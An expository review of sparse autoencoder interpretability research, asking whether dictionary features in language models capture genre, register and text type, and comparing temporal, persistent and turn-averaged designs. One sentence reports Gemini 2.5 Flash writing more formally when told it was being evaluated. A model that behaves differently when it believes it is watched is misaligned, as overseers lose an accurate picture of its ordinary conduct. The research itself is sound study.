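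Bricken and colleagues also describe several much more selective features, including ones for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, which is a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In the 512-feature dictionary, one feature seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. These selective features are the closest counterpart to the context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found.

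To check the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues scored tokens by how much more likely they are in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The feature misses some Arabic text, including several uses of the prefix that means "the", but a second Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. Setting the main feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, which shows that the model uses the feature.

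Bricken and colleagues chose these examples partly because the characters define them. They note that most of their features, such as one for text about fantasy games, have no such simple formula. Neither do legal prose or news reports, so the most careful checks cover kinds of text that are easy to define but tell us little about register. A feature for Arabic script might not even need context, because a single Arabic character identifies the script. The DNA feature is more like a text-type signal because it relies more on context. A token such as "CAT" can also appear in ordinary English, and the feature may be inactive for the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long sequence it is the only active feature.

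A feature can be active only in a recognisable context even when the model has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and some of its features were active only in familiar contexts such as LaTeX or code, though on seemingly arbitrary parts of them. A feature's effects on the model's predictions are better evidence of what the model has learned, because the autoencoder isn't trained on those effects.

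### Features for one token in one kind of text

Bricken and colleagues found many more features that combine a token with a context. The 512-feature dictionary has one for "the" in mathematical prose and another for the opening angle bracket in HTML. The mathematical feature is strongest on "the" but is also active on words such as "special" and "this", which can also come before a noun. It raises the probability of words like "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

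Bricken and colleagues had not expected this. A model could instead have one feature for "the" and another for mathematics, and use them together. One explanation for the combined features is that they allow sharper predictions. A one-layer model gives each possible next token a score, and a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Two separate features can only add their contributions to these scores. In an invented example with three possible next words, "the" adds 3 to the score of every noun, and mathematics adds 3 to every mathematical word:

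| Next word | From "the" | From mathematics | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| remainder | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.91 |
| house | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.045 |
| therefore | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.045 |

If "remainder" follows 99% of the time, these two features give it too low a probability. Increasing the contribution from mathematics would help, but it would also make "therefore" more likely everywhere else in mathematical text. A feature for "the" in mathematics avoids this, because it can add another 2.5 to the logit of "remainder" alone, which brings its probability to 0.99.

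The other explanation is that the autoencoder's penalty on total feature strength creates the combined features during training. Suppose the model represents "the" and mathematics as two perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing both with separate features requires a total strength of $1 + 1 = 2$, while a single feature pointing along their sum requires only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The dictionary might then contain a feature for the combination even if the model represents the two properties separately. Bricken and colleagues think the first explanation is at least partly right, but they don't rule out the second. If the second is also right, the model could contain a general signal for mathematical prose that the dictionary splits into dozens of word-specific features.

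Two other examples from the same model are closer to the genre markers that Biber and Conrad describe. In the 4,096-feature dictionary, one feature is active on "pone", which stands for the journal *PLOS ONE* in some citations, and predicts the full stop that follows. It is active on about 0.02% of tokens, which reflects how much scientific writing The Pile contains. In a larger dictionary, a series of features becomes active along the stock phrase about "merchantability" and "fitness for a particular purpose" in open-source software licences. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the model has memorised the phrase. The phrase is legal language, but these licences often appear at the top of source code files, so the features may reflect GitHub data more than court opinions.

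In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic later applied the method to a much larger model, the commercial chat model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. They found features for individual elements of code syntax, which resemble syntax highlighting when displayed together on Python code. Some of these features also activate on Java, a related language, but not on more distant ones such as Haskell.

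Other features respond to layout and are active at particular positions in a list, regardless of what the items are. They are inactive on the first line, probably because the text is not yet recognizable as a list.

Templeton and colleagues tested one code feature in more detail. It is active on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, and on errors such as division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. When they forced the feature to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. The feature wouldn't help to identify code in general, since it is inactive on code that works.

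### Groups of features that mark a text type together

A simple group of features in the one-layer model relates to IRC chat transcripts. One feature raises the probability of certain tokens, and when one of those tokens appears, another feature activates at the next position. A typical output might be a username in angle brackets followed by a short remark about Ubuntu. Four features form a similar system for HTML. The features in these systems are linked only because the text has regular patterns, and Bricken and colleagues note that the model didn't learn them as a system.

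A pair of features can also identify a data source. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for pairs in 5,000 texts from The Pile. They used a dictionary of 65,536 features from the company Goodfire, trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Most of the features already had labels, which a language model had written after reading phrases that did and did not activate them. Jiang and colleagues measured how often two features occur in the same document with normalised pointwise mutual information:

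$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}.$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of documents that contain feature $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share that contain both. The result is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. For example, if one feature occurs in 5% of documents, another in 4% and both in 3%, the value is about 0.77. Jiang and colleagues then discarded pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because those correlations are expected. To test the method, they added ten generated texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 texts from The Pile, and the method recovered them.

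Two of the real pairs came from sources in The Pile. Features for questions and answers occurred with features for software in Stack Exchange-style discussions. Features for biography occurred with features for categories in Wikipedia articles that still had their category lists. Each pair combines a topic with a form, which makes it more specific than either feature alone. The Wikipedia pair also depends partly on the category lists, which are leftover page data. Neither pair shows that the model has a single feature for encyclopedia articles or for forum posts.

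In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped all the features in a dictionary at once. They used Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and a dictionary of about 16,000 features trained on the residual stream at layer 12. On average, 41 features are active on each token. They ran up to 1,024 tokens from each of 50,000 documents in The Pile through the model and divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens. They counted two features as occurring together if both had a strength above 1 somewhere in the same block. Because the blocks are long, the count can include pairs of features that occur in the same document even if they are never active on the same token.

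To turn these counts into a measure of similarity, they used the phi coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{p(i,j) - p(i)\,p(j)}{\sqrt{p(i)\,[1 - p(i)]\;p(j)\,[1 - p(j)]}}.$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of blocks that contain feature $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share that contain both $i$ and $j$. The numerator is how often the two features occur together minus how often they would by chance. Suppose two features each occur in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they occur together in 80, phi is 0.78. If they occur together in 10, the number expected by chance, phi is 0. A simpler measure, the share of blocks where the features are both present or both absent, would be 0.96 in the first case and still 0.82 in the second, because most blocks contain neither feature.

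Li and colleagues then used spectral clustering, which divides items into groups with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. The method required the number of groups as input but used no information about where the documents came from.

With two groups, about half the features were active mainly on code and mathematics, and the rest mainly on English text. With three groups, the code and mathematics group remained, and the English features split into one group active on short messages and dialogue and another active on long scientific papers. Li and colleagues also tried four other measures of co-occurrence, and all of them produced a code and mathematics group.

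These descriptions of the three groups come from a separate step, in which Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents through the model and calculated, for each block, the share of each group's features that was active. Using shares keeps a group from ranking first just because it has more features. If 60 of 5,000 features in one group are active and 66 of 6,000 in another, the first group ranks higher, with 1.2% against 1.1%. They then counted how often each group had the highest share in each source of The Pile. The code and mathematics group ranked first unusually often in code and mathematics documents, the dialogue group in chat comments and parliamentary proceedings, and the third group in scientific papers.

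This breakdown is the main evidence that the groups correspond to text types. For code and scientific papers, topic could explain it equally well, since a set of features for biomedical vocabulary would also win often on biomedical articles. Topic explains the dialogue group less well, because Ubuntu chat and European Parliament debates have little subject matter in common. In both, however, people address one another, so the grouping may partly follow register. Still, a group of several thousand features can favour dialogue even if most of the individual features have nothing to do with it.

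Li and colleagues also report two tests of a different question, whether features that occur together also point in similar directions. First, they regrouped the features using only the angles between their directions and compared the two groupings with a score that corrects for chance agreement. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the results with shuffled labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction. On the 20% of features held out from training, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the results with random directions.

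So the link between co-occurrence and direction is very unlikely to be due to chance. The huge numbers don't mean the link is strong, though, because with thousands of features even modest agreement would be far beyond what chance would produce. Neither test used the document labels, so neither adds to the evidence about text types.

### What has been documented for each kind of text

The table lists the documented features and groups. "One-layer model" is the small transformer that Bricken and colleagues trained.

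| Kind of text | Features | Model and layer | Dictionary size | How the researchers checked the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | Biography features paired with category features | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 50 | 65,536 | Jiang and colleagues read texts that activated both |
| Legal text | A series of features along one phrase in software licences | One-layer model, MLP | Between 16,384 and 131,072 | Bricken and colleagues followed the active features through the phrase |
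| Forum posts | Question-and-answer features paired with software features | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 50 | 65,536 | Jiang and colleagues read texts that activated both |
| Chat transcripts | Several features that follow one another in IRC logs | One-layer model, MLP | 512 | Bricken and colleagues traced which tokens each feature predicts |
| Chat and parliamentary debate | One of three groups of features | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | About 16,000 | Li and colleagues counted the group's wins in each Pile source |
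| Academic papers | "The" in mathematical prose | One-layer model, MLP | 512 | Bricken and colleagues compared the active tokens with the predicted words |
| Academic papers | "Pone" in citations | One-layer model, MLP | 4,096 | Bricken and colleagues compared it with a similar feature in a second model |
| Academic papers | One of three groups of features | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | About 16,000 | Li and colleagues counted the group's wins in each Pile source |
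| Code | Errors in code | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | About 1 million | Templeton and colleagues tested code in several languages, then steered the model |
| Code and mathematics | One of three groups of features | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | About 16,000 | Li and colleagues counted the group's wins in each Pile source |
| Email | No documented feature | – | – | – |
| Patents | No documented feature | – | – | – |

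The two empty rows are weak evidence that such features don't exist. A paper describes perhaps a few dozen features out of thousands or millions, and researchers tend to choose ones that are easy to check or relevant to safety. Some dictionary very likely has a patent feature, since Gurnee and colleagues found a single neuron for patents in a model trained on The Pile. Bricken and colleagues published a browser that shows example texts for each feature in 90 dictionaries, so anyone can look for a patent feature in the one-layer model.

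Templeton and colleagues describe a search method that would suit this task. They run a varied set of texts with the desired property through the model, keep the features that are active on all of them, and discard any that are also active on comparison texts. For patents, engineering articles about the same inventions would make good comparison texts, because features for the subject matter would be active on both sets and be discarded.

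Newer open models also have public dictionaries, including collections for Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, but the researchers who release them mostly evaluate properties other than text-type features. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) add dictionaries for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the two smaller models, the dictionaries cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer. He and colleagues measure how accurately a dictionary rebuilds the activations, and how well the model still predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. A dictionary could do well on both measures without having a feature for court opinions. Their case study of individual features is about how models refuse requests.

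The training data may also limit what these Qwen3 dictionaries contain. He and colleagues trained them on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that probably includes few chat logs or patents. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that chemical elements mentioned often in the training data almost always had their own features, while rarely mentioned elements did not. If the same is true of text types, a search for patent features should start with a dictionary trained on a broad mixture of sources.

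### Comparing and sorting texts by properties other than topic

Researchers can also use a dictionary to analyse text. Jiang and colleagues pass each document through Llama 3.3 70B and record each feature's highest strength on any token. The result is a list of 65,536 numbers, most of them zero, each with a readable label. The documents can come from any source, including other language models. Because the list keeps only the highest value, a feature that is active throughout a document can get the same value as one that is active on a single word.

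Jiang and colleagues compare two collections of documents by calculating the share of each collection that activates a given feature on more than one token, then ranking the features by the difference. In one test, they had a model answer the same questions in different tones, which holds the topic roughly constant. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the top five features with the true tone and scored each match as 1 (the same), 0.5 (related) or 0. The average score was 0.8.

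An earlier account of the project, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, lists some of these features. For a casual tone, the top feature had a label about slang and informal speech. For an "organized" tone, two of the top three features concerned the start of questions in question-and-answer formats. The other had a label about the Qt software framework and other technical terms that begin with Q. The rewritten answers were presumably not about Qt, so this feature may respond to the letter Q that introduces a question. In that case, the comparison found a real difference in layout, but the feature's label is misleading.

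The average for film genres was 0.75, but this is weaker evidence about text types because all the texts were descriptions of films, which can be the same kind of text even when their subjects differ. The top features for war films, for example, included ones for soldiers' hardships and military ranks.

The method also detected a change of register in a model's answers. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, 2,000 programming problems, with and without a message that it was being evaluated. They used a language model to check each answer, and the share that gave formal definitions in an academic tone was 18 percentage points higher with the message. Across such comparisons, a pipeline that relied only on language models used two to eight times as many tokens as this method and proposed differences that were smaller on average.

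The features' labels make it possible to group texts without regard to topic. Jiang and colleagues keep only the features whose labels are close to a chosen phrase, such as "step by step reasoning", and compare documents by how many of those features they share. They tested this on 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems. Standard text embeddings, which represent a passage as a list of unlabeled numbers, grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time and speed. The filtered features grouped them by how they were written. One group used sequence words like "First" and "Then", another used connectives such as "so" and "since", and the third gave the calculations directly.

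These groups were less distinct than some of the groups by subject. A language model given only the group descriptions assigned 75%, 55% and 73% of the solutions to the correct group, compared with 98%, 94% and 42% for the groups by subject. Random guessing among three groups would be right about 33% of the time, so the groups do differ in writing style, but they overlap. The features could sort 960 artificial news paragraphs separately by topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style, while the embeddings mostly sorted them by topic.

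The approach doesn't work for every property. According to the earlier account, neither the features nor the embeddings sorted real tweets by sentiment or emotion in a way that matched the human labels. The account suggests this is partly because every feature counts equally, so a minor one can affect the result as much as an important one. The approach may also have succeeded with sentiment in the news paragraphs because a language model expresses sentiment clearly when asked to.

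Jiang and colleagues also used the features to search for texts with a given property. When they searched for a model stuck in a loop, the features returned a text that repeated the same French words over and over, while ordinary search with embeddings returned a passage that discussed a corrupted memory. Over six collections of 10,000 texts each, the features generally matched or beat the alternatives. They did best on chat responses, reasoning traces and The Pile, and less well on biology abstracts and short stories. The dictionary came from chatbot conversations, so it may have fewer useful features for kinds of text that are rare in chat.

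*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) applies a similar approach to generated books, using a dictionary of 82,944 features, at most 64 of which can be active on a token. The researchers first collect recurring writing behaviours from the books, then look for features that consistently accompany them. This lets them look for habits that nobody had thought to list in advance.

Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 examples used to train Tulu-3, an open chat model, and found that features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The cause was a set of mathematics answers that contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts in different formats. Tulu-3 tended to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes used it for programming problems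 too. The model had partly learned to link the phrase to the form of the question, not just to mathematics.

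## Do sparse dictionaries capture the document, or only the token being read?

A standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) mostly captures the token. It encodes the activation at each position without using the neighbouring ones, and many of its features respond to a particular word or phrase, whereas the kind of text usually stays the same for hundreds or thousands of tokens. Since late 2025, researchers have proposed four designs to capture longer-lasting information, and the clearest results show that they capture a passage's subject. Hardly any of the tests involved genre or register, so it is unclear whether the designs would capture those equally well.

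### Why a standard dictionary favours the token

An SAE that reads one token at a time still has access to context, because attention has already brought information from earlier tokens into the residual stream. Its dictionary could therefore have a feature that is active on every token of every patent.

Such a feature would use many activations to repeat the same information. Suppose the dictionary can use 20 features per token, a common setting, and a patent is 500 tokens long. A patent feature would take up 500 of the 10,000 available activations, because the decoder keeps nothing from one token to the next and needs the information again each time. The dictionary can use fewer activations by having one feature for "said" in patents and another for "wherein" in patents. It has to represent those words anyway, and each feature can include the patent's contribution to the model's activation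 vector. Bricken and colleagues found this kind of combination with "the" in mathematical prose. If this happens with most words, information about patents is spread over hundreds of features, each active on only a few tokens, and no single feature represents patents in general.

Larger models have word-specific features too. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 30 features for the word "the" in a single public dictionary.

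Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace the problem to the training loss, which is a sum of separate terms for each token. In probabilistic terms, minimising such a sum amounts to assuming that the feature strengths $z_t$ at different tokens are independent:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t).$$

If 1% of a corpus's tokens come from patents, assuming that tokens are independent gives a patent feature a probability of $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ of being active on two tokens in a row. The true figure is close to 0.01, since the token after a patent token nearly always belongs to the same patent. Training under this assumption can still produce features that stay active across many tokens, such as the base64 feature that Bricken and colleagues describe, but it doesn't reward that continuity.

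The loss also assumes that every token needs about the same number of features. Lubana and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of activations on texts from The Pile, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, and found that it rises steadily with position in the text. They prove that when the number of features allowed per token is too small for this variation, an accurate SAE has to use different sets of features for some activations that are almost identical. Two neighbouring tokens of a patent could then have no feature in common, even if the model represents the patent in the same way at both. (Many recent SAEs fix only the average number of active features, so they can spend more on some tokens than on others, which should soften the problem.)

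In the same study, the activations at the 500 preceding tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the current token's activation. Some of that is expected by chance, because 500 random directions in a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions would account for about 22% of the variance of a random vector.

### A test on natural and shuffled documents

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) looked for the same continuity in individual features. They trained standard dictionaries of 16,384 features on Pythia-160M (layer 8) and Gemma-2-2B (layer 12), then compared natural Pile documents with a shuffled version. The shuffled version joins whole sentences from different documents, so it is coherent only within each sentence.

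For each feature $j$, they measured how far the residual stream points along the feature's direction, a quantity they call $p_j$. They then calculated how much of the rise in $p_j$ at an active token is still there $\tau$ tokens later:

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid j \text{ active at } t\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_j\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j^{(t)} \mid j \text{ active at } t\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_j\,]}.$$

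If $p_j$ averages 1 over all tokens, 5 where the feature is active and 3 sixteen tokens later, then $R_j(16) = (3-1)/(5-1) = 0.5$.

This persistence declined roughly as a power of the distance, with an exponent of about 0.32 in natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 in shuffled ones. At those rates, persistence at 100 tokens is about 23% of its value at one token in a natural document, but less than 2% in a shuffled one. In natural documents, persistence was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest distance tested. The residual stream therefore still points slightly along a feature's direction long after the token that activated it, whether or not the SAE marks the feature as active there.

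In a second test, Luo and colleagues checked whether the SAE misses any of this. They let each feature's earlier activation add some of that feature's direction to the reconstruction of a later token. On Pythia-160M, this removed 0.89% of a standard SAE's error when the earlier activation was one token back and 0.22% when it was 32 tokens back. Using activations from shuffled text removed none of the error. The gains are real but small, partly because the correction is so restricted.

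Neither test shows what the lasting information is about. Shuffling sentences across The Pile destroys a document's topic, genre, register and source together. A control that mixed sentences only within one source, such as patents with other patents, would break up the topic but leave most of the register intact. Any remaining persistence could then count as evidence that the lasting information is about text type.

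### Keeping features similar on neighbouring tokens

Temporal SAEs, the design that Bhalla and colleagues propose, split the dictionary in advance into "high-level" features (20%) and "low-level" features (80%). The high-level features have to rebuild the activation as well as they can alone, and the full set then has to rebuild it too. An extra loss, which applies only to the high-level features, encourages them to stay similar from one token to the next. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be their strengths at token $t$ of sequence $i$, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of strengths are proportional and 0 if they have no active feature in common. The main term, for a batch of $N$ sequences, is

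$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}.$$

For example, a batch might contain one patent and one chat log. If the features at a patent token have a similarity of 0.9 to those at the previous patent token and 0.1 to those at the chat token, the fraction is $e^{0.9}/(e^{0.9}+e^{0.1}) \approx 0.69$ and the loss is about 0.37. If the high-level features were the same at every token in both documents, both similarities would be 1, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss would rise to 0.69. The loss is therefore lower when features stay constant within a sequence and differ between sequences.

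Topic, genre and source all fit that description. Topic may fit it best, because a large batch from The Pile contains many sequences from the same source but few on the same topic.

Bhalla and colleagues trained temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and probed them with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Probes limited to 1 to 20 features had to identify a token's subject, the question it came from, or its part of speech. Temporal SAEs did much better than standard ones on the first two tasks and about as well on the third, and they reconstructed the activations almost as accurately. The results on Wikipedia and on FineFineWeb, a collection of web pages sorted into domains, followed the same pattern. None of this tests genre or register. Every MMLU item is a four-option exam question, so the genre and layout never change.

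Bhalla and colleagues also tried comparing each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so, instead of the one immediately before it. On Pythia-160M, this raised a five-feature probe's score by 0.11 for identifying the right question, lowered it by 0.10 for part of speech, and barely changed it for subject. Recognising the question is the closest of the three tasks to recognising a document, so comparing more distant tokens might also help with genre.

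They also joined four texts end to end: a biology question, a letter from Charles Darwin, the Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The strongest features changed at the boundaries and stayed fairly steady within each text, although a few continued into the next, unrelated text. The texts differ in genre, source and topic, so the changes could reflect any of the three.

Some of the features do have text-type labels. Those that Bhalla and colleagues used on Gemma-2-2B include "patent descriptions", "court case citations" and "medical case reports", all in the high-level group. The first is a candidate for the patent feature missing from the previous section's examples. Such a feature doesn't require the temporal loss, since a dictionary trained without that loss has one labelled "patent descriptions and technical terms". However, a language model wrote the labels,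 and nobody checked how much of a patent either feature covers.

Such a check also matters for a feature labelled "legal and formal language", which was more active in chatbot answers that human raters had rejected than in those they had preferred. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this mainly to length. The rejected answers averaged 49 tokens and the preferred ones 38, so the raters were not necessarily objecting to formality.

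The split between high-level and low-level features may also be less reliable than it looks. When Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs, the two groups did not differ clearly in how long their signals persisted. On Pythia-160M, the high-level features even changed more abruptly than the low-level ones, the opposite of what Bhalla and colleagues report.

### Separating the predictable part from the new part

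Lubana and colleagues divide the activation rather than the features. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses an attention layer to predict the direction of the current activation from earlier tokens. The part of the activation along that direction is the *predictable* component. The rest is the *novel* component, and only this part has to be sparse.

In the invented two-number example from the first section, $(1, 0)$ stood for legal text and $(0, 1)$ for code. If every earlier token of a court opinion points along $(1, 0)$ and the next activation is $(3, 1)$, the predictable component is $(3, 0)$ and the novel one is $(0, 1)$. The sparse features no longer have to represent the legal character of the text, so they can represent the code instead.

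After the first few lines of a document, its genre and register should mostly be in the predictable component, along with its topic, its language and the events of the last paragraph. Lubana and colleagues tested the component on garden path sentences (which initially mislead the reader), stories that divide into events, and user-assistant conversations. It reflected the correct reading of the sentences and distinguished the events in the stories and the turns in the conversations. The event result shows that the component changes within a single story, even though the genre stays the same. Separating user from assistant comes closer to register, since the two write differently, but they also differ in role and layout markers. None of these tests used genre or register labels.

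The predictable component is also hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues trained a version with 16,384 features on Gemma-2-2B and found that an average of about 3,700 were nonzero at each token, compared with about 20 in a standard SAE. A researcher would still need a probe or some other tool to find the text type in this component. Their version also explained less of the variance in the activations, 62% against 73% for a standard SAE. This comparison may be unfair to the method, because the attention layer has about a billion parameters and they trained it on only about 500 million tokens, to match the other designs.

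### Averaging over a turn or a whole document

A simpler option is to average the activations before the SAE sees them. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, did this with conversations between people and chatbots. For a turn of $n$ tokens, the input is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t,$$

and everything else about the SAE stays the same. A signal of strength 2 on each of 100 tokens still has strength 2 after averaging, while a signal of strength 10 on just one of them shrinks to 0.1.

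Averaging over a passage suits register because it preserves information about how often words and structures occur. One-off genre markers, such as the greeting in a letter, would mostly disappear. Averaging also preserves information about vocabulary, so it doesn't separate register from topic.

Der and colleagues trained their dictionary on layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with 32,768 features, about 128 of which are active per turn. For comparison, they trained a standard SAE on the individual tokens of the same conversations and took the sum or maximum of each feature's strength over the turn. Anthropic's Claude described every feature and summarised 2,000 unseen turns under 24 headings, including the type of text, its structure, its tone and its level of formality.

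| Test | Turn-averaged features | Token features, summed | Token features, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons in which Claude found the features' descriptions the more complete | 87.9% | 60.2% | 67.0% |
| Share of turns that Claude picked out from ten candidates using the descriptions | 73.9% | 87.0% | 95.0% |

Turn-averaged features thus described a turn more fully, while token features made it easier to recognise. A rare word identifies a text well but is weak evidence of what kind of text it is.

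These scores pool all 24 headings, so they don't show whether the features describe text type or formality any better than topic. The scores also depend on the judge. In a check on the judging method, Der and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Sonnet's answer for it, a common way to get output in a fixed format. The turn-averaged features then won only 49.1% of comparisons, about what guessing would give. They won 63% to 83% in three other set-ups.

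In an experiment closer to genre and register, Der and colleagues took two sets of answers from an earlier study of chatbot personas. The chatbot had been told to write like verse in one set and to be factual and unadorned in the other. They ran both sets through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and ranked the features by the ratio of their average strengths. The top turn-averaged feature, for writing poems and rhymes, was about 610 times stronger in the poetic answers. The top token feature, for words in verse, was about 460 times stronger. For a theatrical style, both dictionaries ranked a feature for archaic, flowery language first. Standard token features can therefore pick up a pronounced style once a researcher adds them up over a passage.

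The result was less clear for concise answers. The top turn-averaged feature was labelled as refusals and borderline harmful content, and a feature labelled "terse, compressed factual statements" came third. The styles in this experiment came from explicit instructions, and Der and colleagues inspected only the top features. A test on labelled genres would also have to show that a feature stays inactive on the other genres.

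Der and colleagues applied the method to a whole document by averaging a computer graphics paper of 30,023 tokens into one vector. The active features included some for research abstracts, some for the opening paragraphs of academic articles, and several for the paper's subject. The token SAE also found features for academic writing but found none for computer graphics. The paper is one of two documents they chose from about 50, so this result doesn't show how often the method finds such features.

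An SAE can also be trained on document *embeddings*. A separate embedding model turns each document into a single vector, so every feature the SAE learns applies to a whole document rather than a token. But the features depend on what the embedding model keeps, and many such models are built to place texts with similar meanings close together. The standard embeddings that Jiang and colleagues tested mostly grouped texts by subject. With such embeddings, much of the information about register might be lost before the SAE is trained.

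A turn-averaged feature is a direction in the language model's own activations, so a researcher can add or remove it and see how the model's predictions change. A feature from a separate embedding model describes the documents but isn't direct evidence about the model that generates text. Der and colleagues used an embedding model only to score feature descriptions and did not train an SAE on it, so their results don't show how the two approaches compare on genre or register.

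### A separate decay rate for each feature

Persistent SAEs, the design from Luo and colleagues, let training decide how long each feature lasts. An encoder computes a sparse activation $a_j^{(t)}$ for feature $j$ at token $t$, as in a standard SAE. The feature also has a running state $h_j$, which the decoder uses in place of the activation:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}.$$

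The persistence $\lambda_j$ lies between 0 and 0.999, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the SAE. At 0, the state is the current activation. At higher values, more of the old state remains and each new activation counts for less. If $\lambda_j = 0.9$, a single activation of 10 raises the state only from 0 to 1. Because of the factor $1-\lambda_j$, the state levels off at 10 under a constant activation of 10, whatever the persistence.

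After $n$ more tokens, a fraction $\lambda_j^n$ of a contribution is left.

| Persistence $\lambda_j$ | Left after 10 tokens | Left after 100 tokens | Tokens until half is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | Almost nothing | 1 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 69 |

Most of the learned persistence values are low. On Pythia-160M the median is about 0.13, so the typical feature loses 87% of a contribution by the next token, and only 5% of features exceed roughly 0.44. The slowest example that Luo and colleagues list for Gemma-2-2B has a persistence of 0.92, which leaves 43% of a contribution after 10 tokens and about 1.5% after 50. Training on longer sequences made little difference. Larger models tended to have slower features, but even at Pythia-12B's median of 0.34, a contribution mostly fades within a few tokens.

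A feature with such a short memory can't retain information from a document's first page, so it has to be activated repeatedly as the document goes on, with the running state smoothing over the gaps. Repeated activation is possible because the model's own activations still contain the earlier context.

### What the slowest features predict

Luo and colleagues joined segments of MMLU questions from five subjects, including astronomy and European history, and trained a probe to identify the current subject at each token. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random token from a subject above a random token from elsewhere, which is 0.5 for guessing. The table shows the results on Gemma-2-2B, where 1% of the dictionary is about 164 features.

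| Dictionary | Which features come first | AUC with 1% | AUC with all | Variance rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | Random | 0.52 | 0.79 | 73% |
| Standard SAE with a running average added afterwards ($\lambda = 0.9$) | Random | 0.64 | 0.91 | 25% |
| Persistent SAE | Random | 0.56 | 0.83 | 73% |
| Persistent SAE | Slowest | 0.80 | 0.83 | 73% |

The slowest 1% of the features, which Luo and colleagues identified without subject labels, predict the subject almost as well as the whole dictionary. The standard SAE needs far more features for a similar score, perhaps because it spreads the subject across many of them.

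The second row complicates this, because a plain running average of an ordinary dictionary's features predicts the subject better than the Persistent SAE does when all features are available. The standard features evidently already contained the information, and averaging over tokens was enough to recover it. However, the averaged features no longer reconstruct the activations. The Persistent SAE can both reconstruct the activations and predict the subject, and it puts most of the subject information in a small, identifiable group of features.

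Luo and colleagues also examined the slow features within one sequence made of sentences from four subjects. The average cosine similarity between two tokens' states was 0.57 higher when the tokens came from the same subject than from different subjects. For the raw activations of the same features, the difference was 0.03. A running average makes the states of neighbouring tokens more alike whatever the feature represents, so part of this contrast comes from the averaging itself.

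All of these results concern subject matter. The probes used exam questions in a single format, as in the tests of Temporal SAEs, and Luo and colleagues ran no test on genre or register. The slow features they describe are mostly about topics such as cosmology, high-performance cars and cancer research, so persistence might not be a good way to find text-type features. One slow feature, for self-acceptance in "personal growth narratives", may be partly about a genre.

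Several of the *fast* features, however, respond to wording that identifies a text type. One is active on "U.S. Pat. No.", which introduces a patent citation, another on the standard wording of software licences, and others on SQL commands and web addresses. These phrases are short, so a feature that detects one need not stay active for long. A researcher who kept only the slowest 1% of features would discard some of the clearest markers of patents and code.

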